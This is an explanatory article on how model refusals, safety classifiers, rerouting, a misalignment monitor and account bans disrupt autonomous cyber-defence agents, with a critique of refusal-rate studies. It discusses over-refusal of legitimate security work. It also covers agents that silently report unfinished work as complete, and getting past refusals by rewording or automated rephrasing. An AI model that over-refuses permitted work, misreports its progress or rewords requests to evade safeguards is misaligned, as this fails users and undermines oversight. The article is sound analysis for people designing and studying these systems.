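# When autonomous cyber-defence agents are refused by their own AI models

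## How a chat user repairs a refusal and an agent may not

An autonomous cyber-defence agent, or defensive agent, is an AI system that carries out security work over many steps with little or no human input. It reads alerts, searches logs, examines suspicious files and in some set-ups cuts a machine off the network. It consists of a large language model and a harness, the ordinary software around the model that sends it requests, runs its tool calls and controls what happens next. Many model providers train their models to decline requests that could help a criminal, and some add automated filters for the same purpose. A refusal is when the model, or a system around it, declines a request on safety or policy grounds. Security work attracts refusals because much of it involves handling attackers' tools. Some are false refusals, in which the request was legitimate and the provider intended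 its policy to allow it.

Suppose an alert about a laptop in an accounts department arrives at three in the morning, and a defensive agent has to find out whether someone has broken in. The agent searches the laptop's logs and finds that a document attachment started PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool, and passed it several hundred characters of scrambled text. The investigation now depends on what that script does. The harness sends the script to the model and asks for an explanation, and the model replies with a sentence or two declining to help with malicious code.

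Security analysts routinely ask an AI to explain a suspicious script. Microsoft's training exercise *Conduct a security script analysis* has an analyst paste in a script found on a company machine and ask the AI to "explain what this script does step by step and infer the intent". In Microsoft Defender, according to Microsoft, the analyst clicks Analyze next to the suspicious event and reads the result in a side pane. An analyst who dislikes the result can generate it again, or open a chat window and rephrase the question.

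When a refusal appears in that pane, the person who needed the answer sees it immediately. She can explain which company she works for and why she has the script, ask something narrower, such as which web addresses the script contacts, or try another tool. She can always decode the text by hand, but Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, an essay from a security vendor's research group, complains that each refusal sends the analyst back to manual work, which is slow when an intruder is active. After a break-in in July 2026, staff at the AI platform Hugging Face took a similar step, moving their log analysis to another model when the first ones blocked it (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

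Changing a few words can be enough to get past a refusal. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a student cyber-defence competition. A user asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a freely downloadable model, for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train a competition team. The model refused in one line. The researchers then changed "competition try-out" to "challenge" and removed the mention of training "cyber athletes", and the model supplied an outline of the program. One exchange proves little, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on two tries, but it shows that a small rewording may be enough. It also shows that explaining a request doesn't guarantee an answer, because the researchers got the outline after removing the user's reason for asking.

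### The work of a security operations centre

The laptop alert would normally go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and deals with those it finds. According to the NCSC, the British government's cyber security agency, a SOC's main tool collects logs, correlates them, checks them against rules and issues alerts. Analysts then triage the alerts, deciding which are false alarms and which need attention first. The *SOC Critical Function Guide* (2022) from CREST, an accreditation body for security firms, also lists incident analysis among a SOC's primary functions. This means judging how severe a threat is and what it could do to the organisation, to choose a response.

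The malicious script comes up during that analysis, or investigation. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested agents on this work in *Beyond Success Rate*. They say an analyst has to learn how the logs are organised, write and revise searches, inspect individual events, connect the findings and decide whether outside information is worth paying for. Their test has 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. The researchers gave agents the answers to earlier questions for 23 of these, because the official exercise runs in sequence and later questions can depend on earlier findings.

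Once the team knows what happened, it contains the intrusion, for instance by isolating the laptop or blocking the user's account. Afterwards, someone hardens the system by changing settings so that the same way in no longer works, though ideally this is done before any intrusion.

Software already does a good part of the triage. Google sells an agent that by default starts investigating five minutes after an alert appears. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* says that the agent looks up files and addresses in threat databases, reconstructs which program started which, explains command lines in plain language and plans further searches based on what it has found. It then labels the alert a true or false positive and gives a confidence level. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* reports Google figures showing that an investigation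 takes 60 seconds on average and that the agent had handled more than 5 million alerts by June 2026. At Google's estimate of half an hour per manual review, those alerts would have taken people more than 2.5 million hours, so nobody is going to check each result by repeating the investigation.

### The agent loop

Most agents run on the same simple cycle. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, publishes evaluation software called Inspect, and its *ReAct Agent* documents the most common version of the cycle. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, such as a search of the laptop's logs. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which replies with the next tool call. The cycle continues until the model calls a tool named "submit" with its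 final answer.

The model runs only when it receives a request, and it stops once it has replied. In the laptop case, it cannot reconsider its refusal a minute later or consult a colleague on its own. The exchange continues only if the harness sends another request.

An analyst chooses which lines to paste into a chat, but a simple harness adds each tool result to the conversation as it arrives. If a log search returns attack code, all of it goes into the next request, even if the agent needed only part of it.

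### Why defenders sound like attackers

Defenders have to study attacks. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) lists some of their routine tasks: analysing malware, studying exploits to judge how far the damage could spread, scanning their own networks for weaknesses, and taking apart an attacker's tools to recognise them next time. The research paper he wrote with colleagues gives the example question "how does this persistence mechanism work?" A persistence mechanism lets an intruder keep access after the machine restarts. A responder who wants to remove one and a malware author who wants to copy one can ask about it in exactly the same words.

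This kind of request is called dual-use because its answer would help both attackers and defenders. Asking about the user's purpose doesn't solve the problem, because a malicious user can hide it, as the security company Irregular points out in *Same Request, Different Outcome*. Banning whole topics blocks valuable defensive work. A refusal is therefore not always a mistake, even when the user is honest, since the provider may have decided that the answer is too dangerous to give to everyone who could send that prompt. But providers concede that they also refuse harmless work. Anthropic states in *Refusals and fallback*, its documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, that benign cybersecurity work can trigger cyber refusals.

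Wording is the easier part of the problem to fix, because an analyst can take the word "exploit" out of a question. But the script is evidence, and if she replaced it with something that looks more innocent, she would not learn what ran on the laptop.

### "Cannot rephrase refused queries or retry"

Campbell and his co-authors draw a sharp line between people and agents. Autonomous defensive agents, Campbell and colleagues write in their abstract, "cannot rephrase refused queries or retry". Their argument starts from the repairs available to a person, who can reword, add context or fall back on manual methods, and holds that these disappear once an agent does the work. They imagine an agent that has to detect an intrusion, analyse the malware and harden the machine. At each step it either gets help or fails silently, and it may report the task complete with the system still exposed. (A silent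 failure is a task that passes as finished although a refused step was never done.)

This is an inference, and nobody in the study tested it on an agent. The data are 2,390 prompts from students defending live systems, each with one model reply, so they are evidence of how often models refuse defenders but not of what an agent's harness does after a refusal.

Agents in general can retry after a refusal. Nothing in a model prevents a second request, sending one takes a few lines of code, and Inspect has a setting for it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect's basic agent stops when a provider's filter refuses a request, unless the developer has asked for retries. Another agent in the same package retries three times by default. Two agents could therefore run on the same model, hit the same refusal and end differently because of their default settings.

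Inspect's basic agent also treats a refusal differently when the model writes it as ordinary text. Whenever a reply contains no tool call, the harness by default sends a stock message telling the model to proceed using its best judgement, or to submit its answer if it believes the task is complete. A plain-text refusal of the script request would trigger this message. The model would then receive a second request of sorts, but one that doesn't address the refusal and gives the model a way to finish early.

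Software can also reword a refused prompt. Campbell and his co-authors produced their altered prompts by instructing a language model to remove the signals of authorisation, keep the technical content and output only the new prompt. A harness could do the same after a refusal. In an October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons*, the sample code for a refusal included a comment advising the developer to consider rephrasing the request. Anthropic's current advice, in *Stop reasons and fallback*, is to retry on a fallback model, which is a second model that the harness sends the refused request to.

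The narrower claim still applies to many agents. It holds for any agent whose builder wrote no recovery routine, which is an easy omission, since the basic Inspect agent does not retry after a filter's refusal by default. It also holds for agents whose operators forbid a second attempt. The harness that Kassianik and colleagues used stops a run at the first refusal it detects and scores whatever the agent has produced by then. They used this rule for measurement, but a company could impose it in deployment for a good reason, because people also evade safeguards by rewording a request until it gets through.

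A mechanical retry is in any case worse than the analyst's repair. The Institute's documentation says that repeating a request sometimes works, perhaps because the request is close to the edge of what a filter blocks. Anthropic warns that, for its own models, sending the same request to the same model usually leads to another refusal. The analyst reads the refusal, guesses what triggered it and changes that. She also knows whether her new wording still honestly describes what she wants, which a rewriting routine cannot check.

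### Who is there to notice

If the harness has no routine for handling a refusal, repair depends on a person finding out about it. The chance of that depends on how much the organisation has handed over to the agent, so it helps to consider three arrangements separately.

In the most cautious arrangement, a person approves each step. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* describes a similar manual setting for playbooks, Google's automated response plans, under which the agent does nothing until an analyst runs it from the case. The analyst is then waiting for the result and is likely to notice a refusal if the screen shows it. But one click can start an investigation with many model calls, and the analyst who approved the investigation has not approved each call or necessarily seen it. If a harness requires approval only before tool calls, a refusal gives the approver nothing to review, because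 it proposes no action.

When a person is on call, the agent runs alone and alerts them when it needs to. They will notice a refusal only if the harness turns it into an alert, which ordinary monitoring will not do. Refusals from Anthropic's filters reach the harness as successful responses, so an alarm that watches for errors does not go off, and the company advises developers to count refusals as a separate signal. Google's playbooks let the customer choose whether the playbook stops or skips to the next step when the agent cannot process its input. The documentation gives an unsupported data format as its example and does not mention refusals. If a refusal did count as such a failure, a playbook set to stop would at least leave a stalled case for someone to find, while one set to skip would continue without the analysis.

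In the third arrangement, nobody is watching. Google Cloud's *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI* says a person should keep the final decision, yet Google's playbook guide also suggests closing an alert automatically when the agent returns a false-positive verdict with high confidence. If the agent never learned what the script did but returned such a verdict anyway, the laptop case would close without anyone noticing. An analyst could still open the investigation record, but she would have little reason to once the alert was closed. A refusal can also leave the work unfinished. On Anthropic's hosted agent service, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. In the laptop case, the investigation could stop halfway through at three in the morning, giving an intruder the rest of the night to work.

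## Where a request is blocked and what the agent receives

The harness sends the laptop's script to the provider's API to have it explained. The API is the interface through which programs use a hosted model, which the provider runs and customers reach over the internet. Every response carries a status code, which ordinary software uses to detect problems. A code of 200 means success, and codes in the 400s and 500s mean that something went wrong. A refusal can arrive with either a success code or an error code.

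OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers of safeguards for its Astra model: refusals trained into the model, classifiers in the system around it, and offline detection. By November, OpenAI was telling security customers to expect both system-level messages, which block, slow or reroute a request, and model-level refusals, in which the model replies but declines to help.

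### The model declines in plain text

A model learns in training which requests to decline, and that boundary exists only in its behaviour, so a harness has no list to check the script against. The boundary also differs between models. OpenAI tested its models with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving forbidden help, and found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also has its models refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk, so two companies could send the same script to the same model and get different replies. The post doesn't explain how OpenAI assesses an account, so a security team can't tell whether a month of handling malware has counted against it.

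The harness receives a model refusal as ordinary text with a status code of 200. Responses from Anthropic's Claude models also carry a stop reason, a field that records why the model stopped writing. The value "tool_use" means the model is calling a tool, and "end_turn" means it finished naturally. Anthropic lists refusals written by the model as standard text responses and uses the stop reason "refusal" for those from its classifiers. A model that declines to discuss malicious code has still finished its reply, so the response should carry the same status code and stop reason as one that explains the code.

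Plain-text refusals are hard for software to detect because the only evidence is the wording, which varies. A harness could search for phrases such as "I can't help with", but it would miss a politely worded refusal and could raise a false alarm over a report that quotes the phrase from a phishing email. Half-refusals would be even harder to catch, such as when the model describes PowerShell in general terms but leaves out what the script it was given does.

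Sample code can make the problem worse. One agent loop that Anthropic publishes for developers runs tools while the stop reason is "tool_use" and returns anything else as the final response. If a developer copied it for the laptop agent, it would return the refusal as the result of the investigation, and it would do the same with a classifier's refusal. Elsewhere on the page, Anthropic tells developers to check the stop reason every time, but nothing forces them to.

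### Classifiers around the model

A classifier block comes from a separate automated system that screens requests or responses. As of autumn 2026, Anthropic lists seven models that can return one: Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that the cyber classifiers on the two Opus models look for higher-risk offensive requests, such as writing exploits, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) and searching compiled programs for flaws. Triaging security issues and scanning source code should pass. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that users of the more capable Fable 5 and 5.1 can get help with routine security tasks but should expect high rates of fallback to another model. The laptop investigation falls only partly within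 what is allowed without special access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October 2026, says that customers can triage alerts without such access, but it lists malware analysis among the uses of the first tier of verified access.

Anthropic says that the classifiers review everything the model reads, including files, search results and material from connected services, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. In the laptop case, the goal that the company gave its agent may be innocent, but the classifier also examines the script, which arrives later in a tool result.

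Ordinary requests can be blocked too. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find interesting patterns in some new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points in a programmer's work. Claude Code replied with a message that began "API Error" and cited restrictions on violative cyber content. This is one user's account from April 2026, but it also shows how a product built on the API can change the way a block is reported, since a developer who calls the API directly gets a tidier response.

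When a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic returns status 200, the stop reason "refusal" and a small record with an explanation and a policy category. The category for security work is "cyber", but Anthropic notes that the field can be empty. The explanation is for people to read, since its wording changes and a program that searched for one version would miss another. In Anthropic's sample, the explanation is that the request "could enable cyber harm". AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*, for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, has a sample with the phrase about violative cyber content that Helton saw.

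A defensive agent can also be refused under a category unrelated to hacking, such as "reasoning_extraction", which covers requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning. Anthropic's examples are a running log of the model's reasoning and a "reasoning" field in structured output. A security team might well ask for these so that an auditor can later follow the investigation. The team would then need to change the agent's instructions, perhaps to ask for a short explanation and the evidence behind the result, because rewording the question about the script would not help.

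A program can misread the text that comes with a classifier block. If the classifier stops the model before it has written anything, the content is empty. If it stops the model partway through, the harness may hold the first part of an answer, which Anthropic tells developers to discard. That part could be a paragraph that looks complete, saying that the script downloads a file, but cut off before the explanation of what the file does. A harness that saved whatever text it received would record this as the analysis. According to Anthropic, Claude also sometimes returns an empty reply with "end_turn" when it treats its turn as complete, particularly after a tool result, so empty content isn't a reliable sign of refusal.

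A program can detect a refusal by reading the stop reason, but the labels around that field still indicate success. When requests are submitted as a batch, a refused one comes back marked "succeeded". In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a result of type "success" takes its stop reason from the model's last message, and that reason can be "refusal". The refusal may not appear on the bill either, since Anthropic doesn't charge for a cyber refusal that arrives before any output.

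Anthropic's hosted agent service marks refusals even less clearly. Anthropic advises developers to treat a turn as refused if either the stop reason or the details record has the type "refusal". It also says that a refused turn can have the stop reason "end_turn", and that the details can be missing. Anthropic doesn't rule out both happening on the same turn, in which case this check would miss the refusal.

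Toolkits from other suppliers add their own stop reasons. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, has one for a refusal by a streaming classifier, another for filtered content and a third for a guardrail that stopped generation. A harness that checks only for the first will miss the other two.

According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a suspicious-looking request from a customer whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain may fail with the error code `cyber_policy`. If the model is streaming its answer, the error can arrive partway through. Standard error handling should catch the error, which makes it harder to overlook than Anthropic's refusal, but a generic handler may treat it as a temporary fault and keep resending the request.

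### Slow answers and substitute models

A provider can also hold back a response while it runs further checks. OpenAI introduced such checks for GPT-5.6 in June 2026. The customer waits until the answer continues or the product reports that it cannot show the content. Either the request itself or a high volume of recent requests that looked risky could trigger a check. In the second case, checks could run on every request that the account sent to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, even those unrelated to security. A shorter version of OpenAI's article *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, from late July, leaves out the passage on account-wide checks. OpenAI may have ended the practice or only stopped describing it.

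OpenAI's developer guidance describes delayed streaming as an early, milder measure against a user who may be breaking its rules. If the request fails the check, it stops and no text appears. While the check runs, the delay looks much like a busy server to the harness. A harness with a short time limit might abandon a request that was about to pass and send it again. Under the June rules, the repeated request could extend the period of extra checks if it counts as new risky activity.

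Rerouting avoids the wait by passing the request to a less capable model. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026 as the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors sent high-risk traffic to the older GPT-5.2. API request logs showed which model had answered. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at first displayed a notice of rerouting only in a test version of its command-line tool. People using other versions could get an answer from GPT-5.2 without an on-screen notice until those versions were updated, which was due within days.

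OpenAI has since become more open about substitutions. In June it promised that Codex would not silently switch models through the new checking system, although a user could choose a faster model. Rerouting continues, and in November OpenAI's list of safety messages that customers may see still included a notice that a request had gone to a fallback model to reduce the risk of cyber abuse.

Anthropic handles flagged cyber requests differently depending on the product. In its apps and in Claude Code, a request that the classifiers flag on Opus 5 or 5.5 may run again on Opus 4.8, with a notice. Anthropic says the conversation then stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back. If the user has turned off this fallback, a flagged conversation pauses instead, which stalls an unattended agent. On the API, the harness receives a refusal unless the customer has configured a substitute model.

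Once the customer has configured a substitute, the response includes the name of the model that answered and marks the point of the handoff. Under what Anthropic calls sticky routing, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the substitute for about an hour after a switch. These responses carry no handoff marker, because no model declined anything on that turn. A harness that checks only for the marker will therefore wrongly register a return to the original model. The model name in each response still shows which one answered.

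With quiet rerouting, the agent gets an answer in the format it expected, and the answer may be correct, but the security team can rely on it less. Suppose the team tested its agent on Opus 5.5 and the investigation finishes on Opus 4.8. The weaker model might explain the first stage of the laptop's script but miss a second stage hidden inside it, and a reader could not tell this from the text. A plain-text refusal is easier to notice because it contains a sentence that a later reader would find odd.

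### A monitor that stops the agent for its own conduct

Astra added a safeguard aimed at the agent's behaviour. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews the model's reasoning and actions to check that it has understood its instructions. The monitor focuses on when the agent reads or transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. Incident response often involves both, such as copying logs that contain passwords and deleting malware. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor can flag legitimate activity.

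When the monitor stops a request before any output, the harness receives a 403 error with the code misalignment_policy_violation, which is easy to detect. Recovery is harder because OpenAI tells developers not to retry automatically and gives no general way to resume the conversation. The review also runs while the agent works, so the agent may have finished an action before the stop arrives, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. For example, the agent might already have blocked the accountant's user account, which would then stay blocked without a finished investigation to justify it.

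Whether the monitor can stop an agent depends partly on how the developer built the harness. OpenAI's system can halt a conversation on its Responses API if the harness uses certain features for carrying context from one call to the next. Without those features it can only send alerts, and it doesn't cover the Chat Completions API at all. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before continuing, whereas on the API the task stops. In *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, OpenAI suggests that developers give someone a way to review what the agent did.

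### Losing access for the whole account

The safeguards described so far stop a request or a conversation, but OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's access to a model. It monitors traffic to API models that it rates High or Critical in cyber capability, and may temporarily revoke access when suspicious activity passes an unpublished threshold. Requests then fail with a cyber_policy error. OpenAI mentions a seven-day period and tells customers who need access back sooner to contact support.

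Who loses access depends on whether the customer attaches a safety identifier to its requests, a label showing which end user each one came from. If it doesn't, OpenAI may cut off the entire organisation. If it does, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. This suits a company with thousands of customers, but a security team running its own agents has no such end users. The team could label each agent or analyst separately, but OpenAI doesn't say that it would treat an agent as a user.

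This is the most damaging block because it affects every agent that shares the account. If the laptop agent's malware questions push the organisation over the threshold, the agents sorting new alerts and hardening servers stop too, even if they have never handled anything suspicious. This is most likely to happen during a serious intrusion, when the team most needs its agents, because an intrusion produces a burst of questions about malicious code. Agents that use models outside the restriction might keep working.

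The error code cyber_policy is also ambiguous for customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain. It can mean that one request failed or that the whole organisation has lost access. A harness that treats a loss of access as a single failed request may skip that step and move on to the next, which fails too.

Providers can deactivate consumer accounts entirely. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter for security jobs says that OpenAI deactivated their account after they pasted in candidates' CVs that mentioned penetration testing and exploit development. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether this happened or whether the CVs were the cause. Administrative slips can also affect a whole organisation. According to Anthropic, a customer in the two higher tiers of its verified access that exceeds its seat limit loses the reduced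 restrictions in every workspace until it is back within the limit. The models keep working, but with the ordinary blocks restored.

The table sets out the safeguards as the two companies described them in autumn 2026, except where it gives an earlier date.

| Layer | Trigger | What the program receives | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refusal | Content that the model learned to decline; at OpenAI, also the account's assessed risk | Ordinary text, status 200 | One reply |
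| Classifier block, Anthropic | Flagged content anywhere in what the model reads or writes | Status 200, stop reason "refusal", usually a category | One request, repeated while the content remains |
| Request block, OpenAI | A suspicious request from a customer whose data OpenAI does not retain | Error cyber_policy, sometimes mid-answer | One request |
| Extra checks, OpenAI | Risky content; in June 2026, also many recent risky requests | A delay, then the answer or nothing | One request; in June 2026, possibly every request from the account |
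| Rerouting, OpenAI (February 2026) | Signals of suspicious cyber activity | A normal answer; the model's name in the request logs | Mostly the account, with a planned move to single requests |
| Rerouting, Anthropic | A classifier block, if the API customer has configured a substitute | A normal answer that names the substitute | One request, then often the conversation for about an hour |
| Misalignment monitor, OpenAI | Agent conduct that may not match its instructions | Status 403, misalignment_policy_violation | One conversation |
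| Loss of access, OpenAI | Suspicious activity above a threshold | Error cyber_policy | One end user or the whole organisation |

### Refused turns that stay in the conversation

One blocked request can cause later requests to be blocked too. After a refusal, the script stays in the conversation, which the harness resends with the agent's next question. Even if that question is harmless, such as which addresses the laptop contacted overnight, the classifier reviews the script along with it.

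Anthropic tells developers to reset the conversation after a refusal from its streaming classifiers, which act while the model is writing. Developers can remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or clear the history. Otherwise, the refusals will continue. Security researchers ran into this in Claude Code in April 2026. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Tim Becker had tried to resume several exploit-development sessions and got the same error each time. Once something in a session had triggered the safeguards, even a simple follow-up could fail, and researchers had to start over.

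Starting again is tiresome for a researcher, but the researcher remembers what the session was about. An agent's working knowledge of the case is largely the conversation itself, so if the harness clears the conversation, the agent loses its log searches, timeline and conclusions unless the harness saved them elsewhere. If the harness removes only the offending turn, the agent still loses the script in that turn.

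The offending turn is hard to find because the refusal gives a policy category and an explanation but doesn't identify a passage. The newest tool result is the obvious candidate, but the classifier processed the whole conversation, so an earlier log entry may have contributed. The harness also can't delete a tool result on its own, because Anthropic documents an error for any tool call without one. It has to remove the matching call as well or replace the script with a harmless placeholder.

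Switching to another model leaves the flagged request in the conversation history. Anthropic warns app users that the conversation may fall back again if they return to the original model while that request is still there. Anthropic designed sticky routing to avoid paying on every turn for an attempt that would predictably fail for the same reason.

A harness that doesn't account for blocked requests will resend a flagged script with each new question. If a provider counts suspicious activity across an account, it might count these repeats too, though OpenAI doesn't say how it treats them. In the worst case, a single script on one laptop could cause every agent in the organisation to lose access.

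## How often legitimate defensive requests are refused

To decide how much work to give an agent, a security team needs to know how often the model behind it will refuse legitimate requests. The few researchers who have measured this found rates ranging from almost never to more than half the time. Much of the gap comes from differences in what they asked the models to do and what they counted as a refusal.

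### Requests from a student competition

Campbell and colleagues took their 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where professional hackers attack systems that student teams defend. The students wrote the prompts during the contest, so they reflect what defenders want from an AI under pressure. Each prompt got one reply from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, all 2024 models.

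A program then searched the replies for refusal phrases such as "I'm unable to" or "against our guidelines". The researchers meant the search to catch flat refusals, polite deflections and answers too vague to act on, and counted them all as refusals. By this count, the models refused 291 prompts, or 12.2%. In his essay on the study, Campbell calls the 12.2% "outright" refusals and says that degraded answers push the figure higher, but the paper had already counted both in that figure.

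| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All 2,390 | 12.2% |
| Answered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| Answered by GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Answered by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 6.6% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With authorization wording | 21.8% |
| Without authorization wording | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
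| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Claude refused about three times as often as Llama, but the students may have asked the two models different things. The paper doesn't report how many prompts each model received, and the total of 2,390 isn't divisible by three, so the three models can't all have answered the same list.

The differences between tasks matter more to a defensive agent. At these rates, the agent investigating the laptop could search logs without being refused, but about one in three of its requests about the script would be refused. The zero refusal rate for log analysis may not hold for an agent, though, because a log search that returns attack code makes the next request look much more like malware analysis.

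The refusal rates for each task may also rest on very few prompts. The paper doesn't give category sizes, but the 43.8% rate for hardening could come from just 7 refusals in 16 prompts, in which case the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%. For malware analysis, the smallest sample that fits the reported rate is 35 prompts, with 12 refusals. The researchers' software sorted prompts by keyword and assigned any that matched several categories to the first match on its list, which began with malware analysis. A student's question about hardening a server against ransomware would therefore be counted as malware analysis.

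The researchers also planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score. That might have shown whether refusals hurt the defenders, but the paper reports no result for this comparison.

### Errors in the refusal count

To check the program that counted refusals, three of the researchers read 200 replies and voted on which ones were refusals. The program's labels matched the majority vote on 80% of the replies. It marked half of the replies as refusals, while the researchers marked 35%. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged 35 replies and missed 5 refusals, so about a third of the replies it flagged in this sample were not refusals.

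One cause may be the phrases the program searched for, which included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A correct explanation of the laptop's script might well include the words "potentially malicious", and the program would then record a refusal. Such errors would raise the recorded refusal rate for malware analysis in particular.

Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds. That would follow if the 200 replies they sampled were typical, but the program flagged 50% of them and only 12.2% of the full set. A random sample would have contained about 24 flagged replies, not 100. The researchers describe the sample as random, but the even split suggests that they took equal numbers of flagged and unflagged replies.

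In that case, the 5 missed refusals came from 100 unflagged replies, out of 2,099 in the full set. At the same error rates, the whole study would have about 102 false alarms and 105 missed refusals. These nearly cancel out, so the overall rate would stay near 12%, although it could easily be several points higher or lower because 5 missed refusals are too few for a reliable estimate.

### Attack words and attack-like meaning

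The models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained one of eleven attack words, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the rest. The paper describes the two groups as semantically equivalent, but the researchers didn't compare two versions of the same request. A prompt about a payload may ask for something riskier than a prompt about a firewall rule. In an appendix, the researchers describe rewording prompts to remove the attack words, which would have been a better test. However, the instructions there tell the rewriting model to keep those words and remove claims of authorization, and the paper gives no result for removing the words.

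The eleven words also appear in few of the refused prompts. The published percentages are consistent with about 118 prompts containing an attack word, of which the models refused 36. If these calculated counts are right, the other 255 refusals, almost nine in ten, were of prompts that contained none of the words.

The researchers then tested whether a prompt's meaning predicts refusal better than its vocabulary does. They converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then trained a classifier to predict from the embedding whether a model had refused the prompt, and scored it by area under the curve (AUC).

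AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen refused prompt a higher risk score than a randomly chosen answered prompt. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. AUC is more useful than accuracy here because refusals are fairly rare. A classifier that always predicted an answer would be right about 88% of the time on this data, but its AUC would be 0.5.

The embeddings reached 0.827, compared with 0.572 for attack words and authorization wording together and 0.569 for the task category. Refused prompts also tended to be similar in meaning. Among the ten prompts nearest in meaning to a refused one, 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3% of those nearest to an answered one. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models respond to a request's resemblance to harmful content, not just to particular words.

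This comparison is weaker than it looks because the word list matches only one prompt in twenty, so it can't predict most refusals, however much those words raise the refusal rate. Based on the estimated counts, the eleven words alone would give an AUC of about 0.54. A longer list might have done much better, and embeddings reflect wording as well as meaning.

Repeated questions could also have improved the embeddings' results. Students on different teams probably had similar problems, and a student who got a refusal may have sent nearly the same prompt again. The paper doesn't mention removing near-copies, and a classifier trained on one copy will easily predict the other. Still, the result suggests that people building a harness are unlikely to prevent most refusals by removing a few alarming words from a request.

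### What counts as a false refusal

Campbell and colleagues treat every refusal as a mistake because every prompt came from a legitimate competitor, but a provider might disagree. Both intruders and defenders use programs that try default passwords, and the user whom Llama refused wanted one for training a team, not for protecting a machine. A provider could reasonably refuse that request from anyone. The researchers didn't compare the 291 refusals with the providers' policies, so the providers may have intended some of the 12.2%.

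In *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta (2024) assembled "borderline" prompts, which look malicious but are harmless. They defined the false refusal rate as the percentage of benign prompts that a model refuses because it mistakes them for unsafe ones. They plotted this rate against the share of real attack requests that the same model refused, since a model could get a false refusal rate of zero by never refusing anything.

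Several models from spring 2024 refused fewer than 15% of the harmless prompts, while CodeLlama-70B, a coding model, refused 70%. These results are dated, but later test sets still measure safety and usefulness together, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of refusal tests.

The approach still depends on someone deciding which prompts are harmless. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that many requests, such as help with scanning a network for open ports, could be safe or unsafe. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Same Request, Different Boundary* by giving ambiguous requests their own category. Three security experts sorted 150 questions from Security StackExchange, a public question-and-answer site, into 50 benign, 50 ambiguous and 50 high-risk questions. The researchers then gave the questions to eight models in chat, including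 Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The models answered almost all the benign questions. On a subset of 25 put to all eight models, they gave full answers 199 times out of 200. On the ambiguous questions, the share of full answers fell to 75.3%, and the rest were partial help, refusals and provider blocks. A researcher could therefore report a false refusal rate of almost zero or far above Campbell's 12.2%, depending on which questions they counted as legitimate.

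### Current models running as agents

All these figures come from chat-style prompts. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, ran ten models as agents, seven of them closed models that customers can reach only through a provider. They gave the agents 430 tasks built around known vulnerabilities and split each into three parts:

- **Analysis:** the agent reads the source code and explains a flaw in it.
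- **Proof of concept:** the agent builds a minimal demonstration that a described flaw is real, such as an input that crashes the program.
- **Exploit:** the agent turns the flaw into an attack, for instance by running its own commands on the server.

The researchers counted every analysis request as safe and every exploit request as risky. For the 430 demonstrations, three security experts rated how much work an attacker would still have to do after getting one, and the researchers classed 157 as safe on that basis. An experiment supported the ratings. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash built a working exploit in 26 of 27 tasks when given one of the most dangerous demonstrations, compared with 15 of 27 without it.

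Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. Requests to demonstrate a flaw account for much of this, because all five models refused all 157 of the safe ones. It's debatable whether those refusals were mistakes, since a provider may want to block any request to demonstrate a flaw, and in almost 18% of the pairs of expert ratings, one expert rated the request safe and the other rated it risky.

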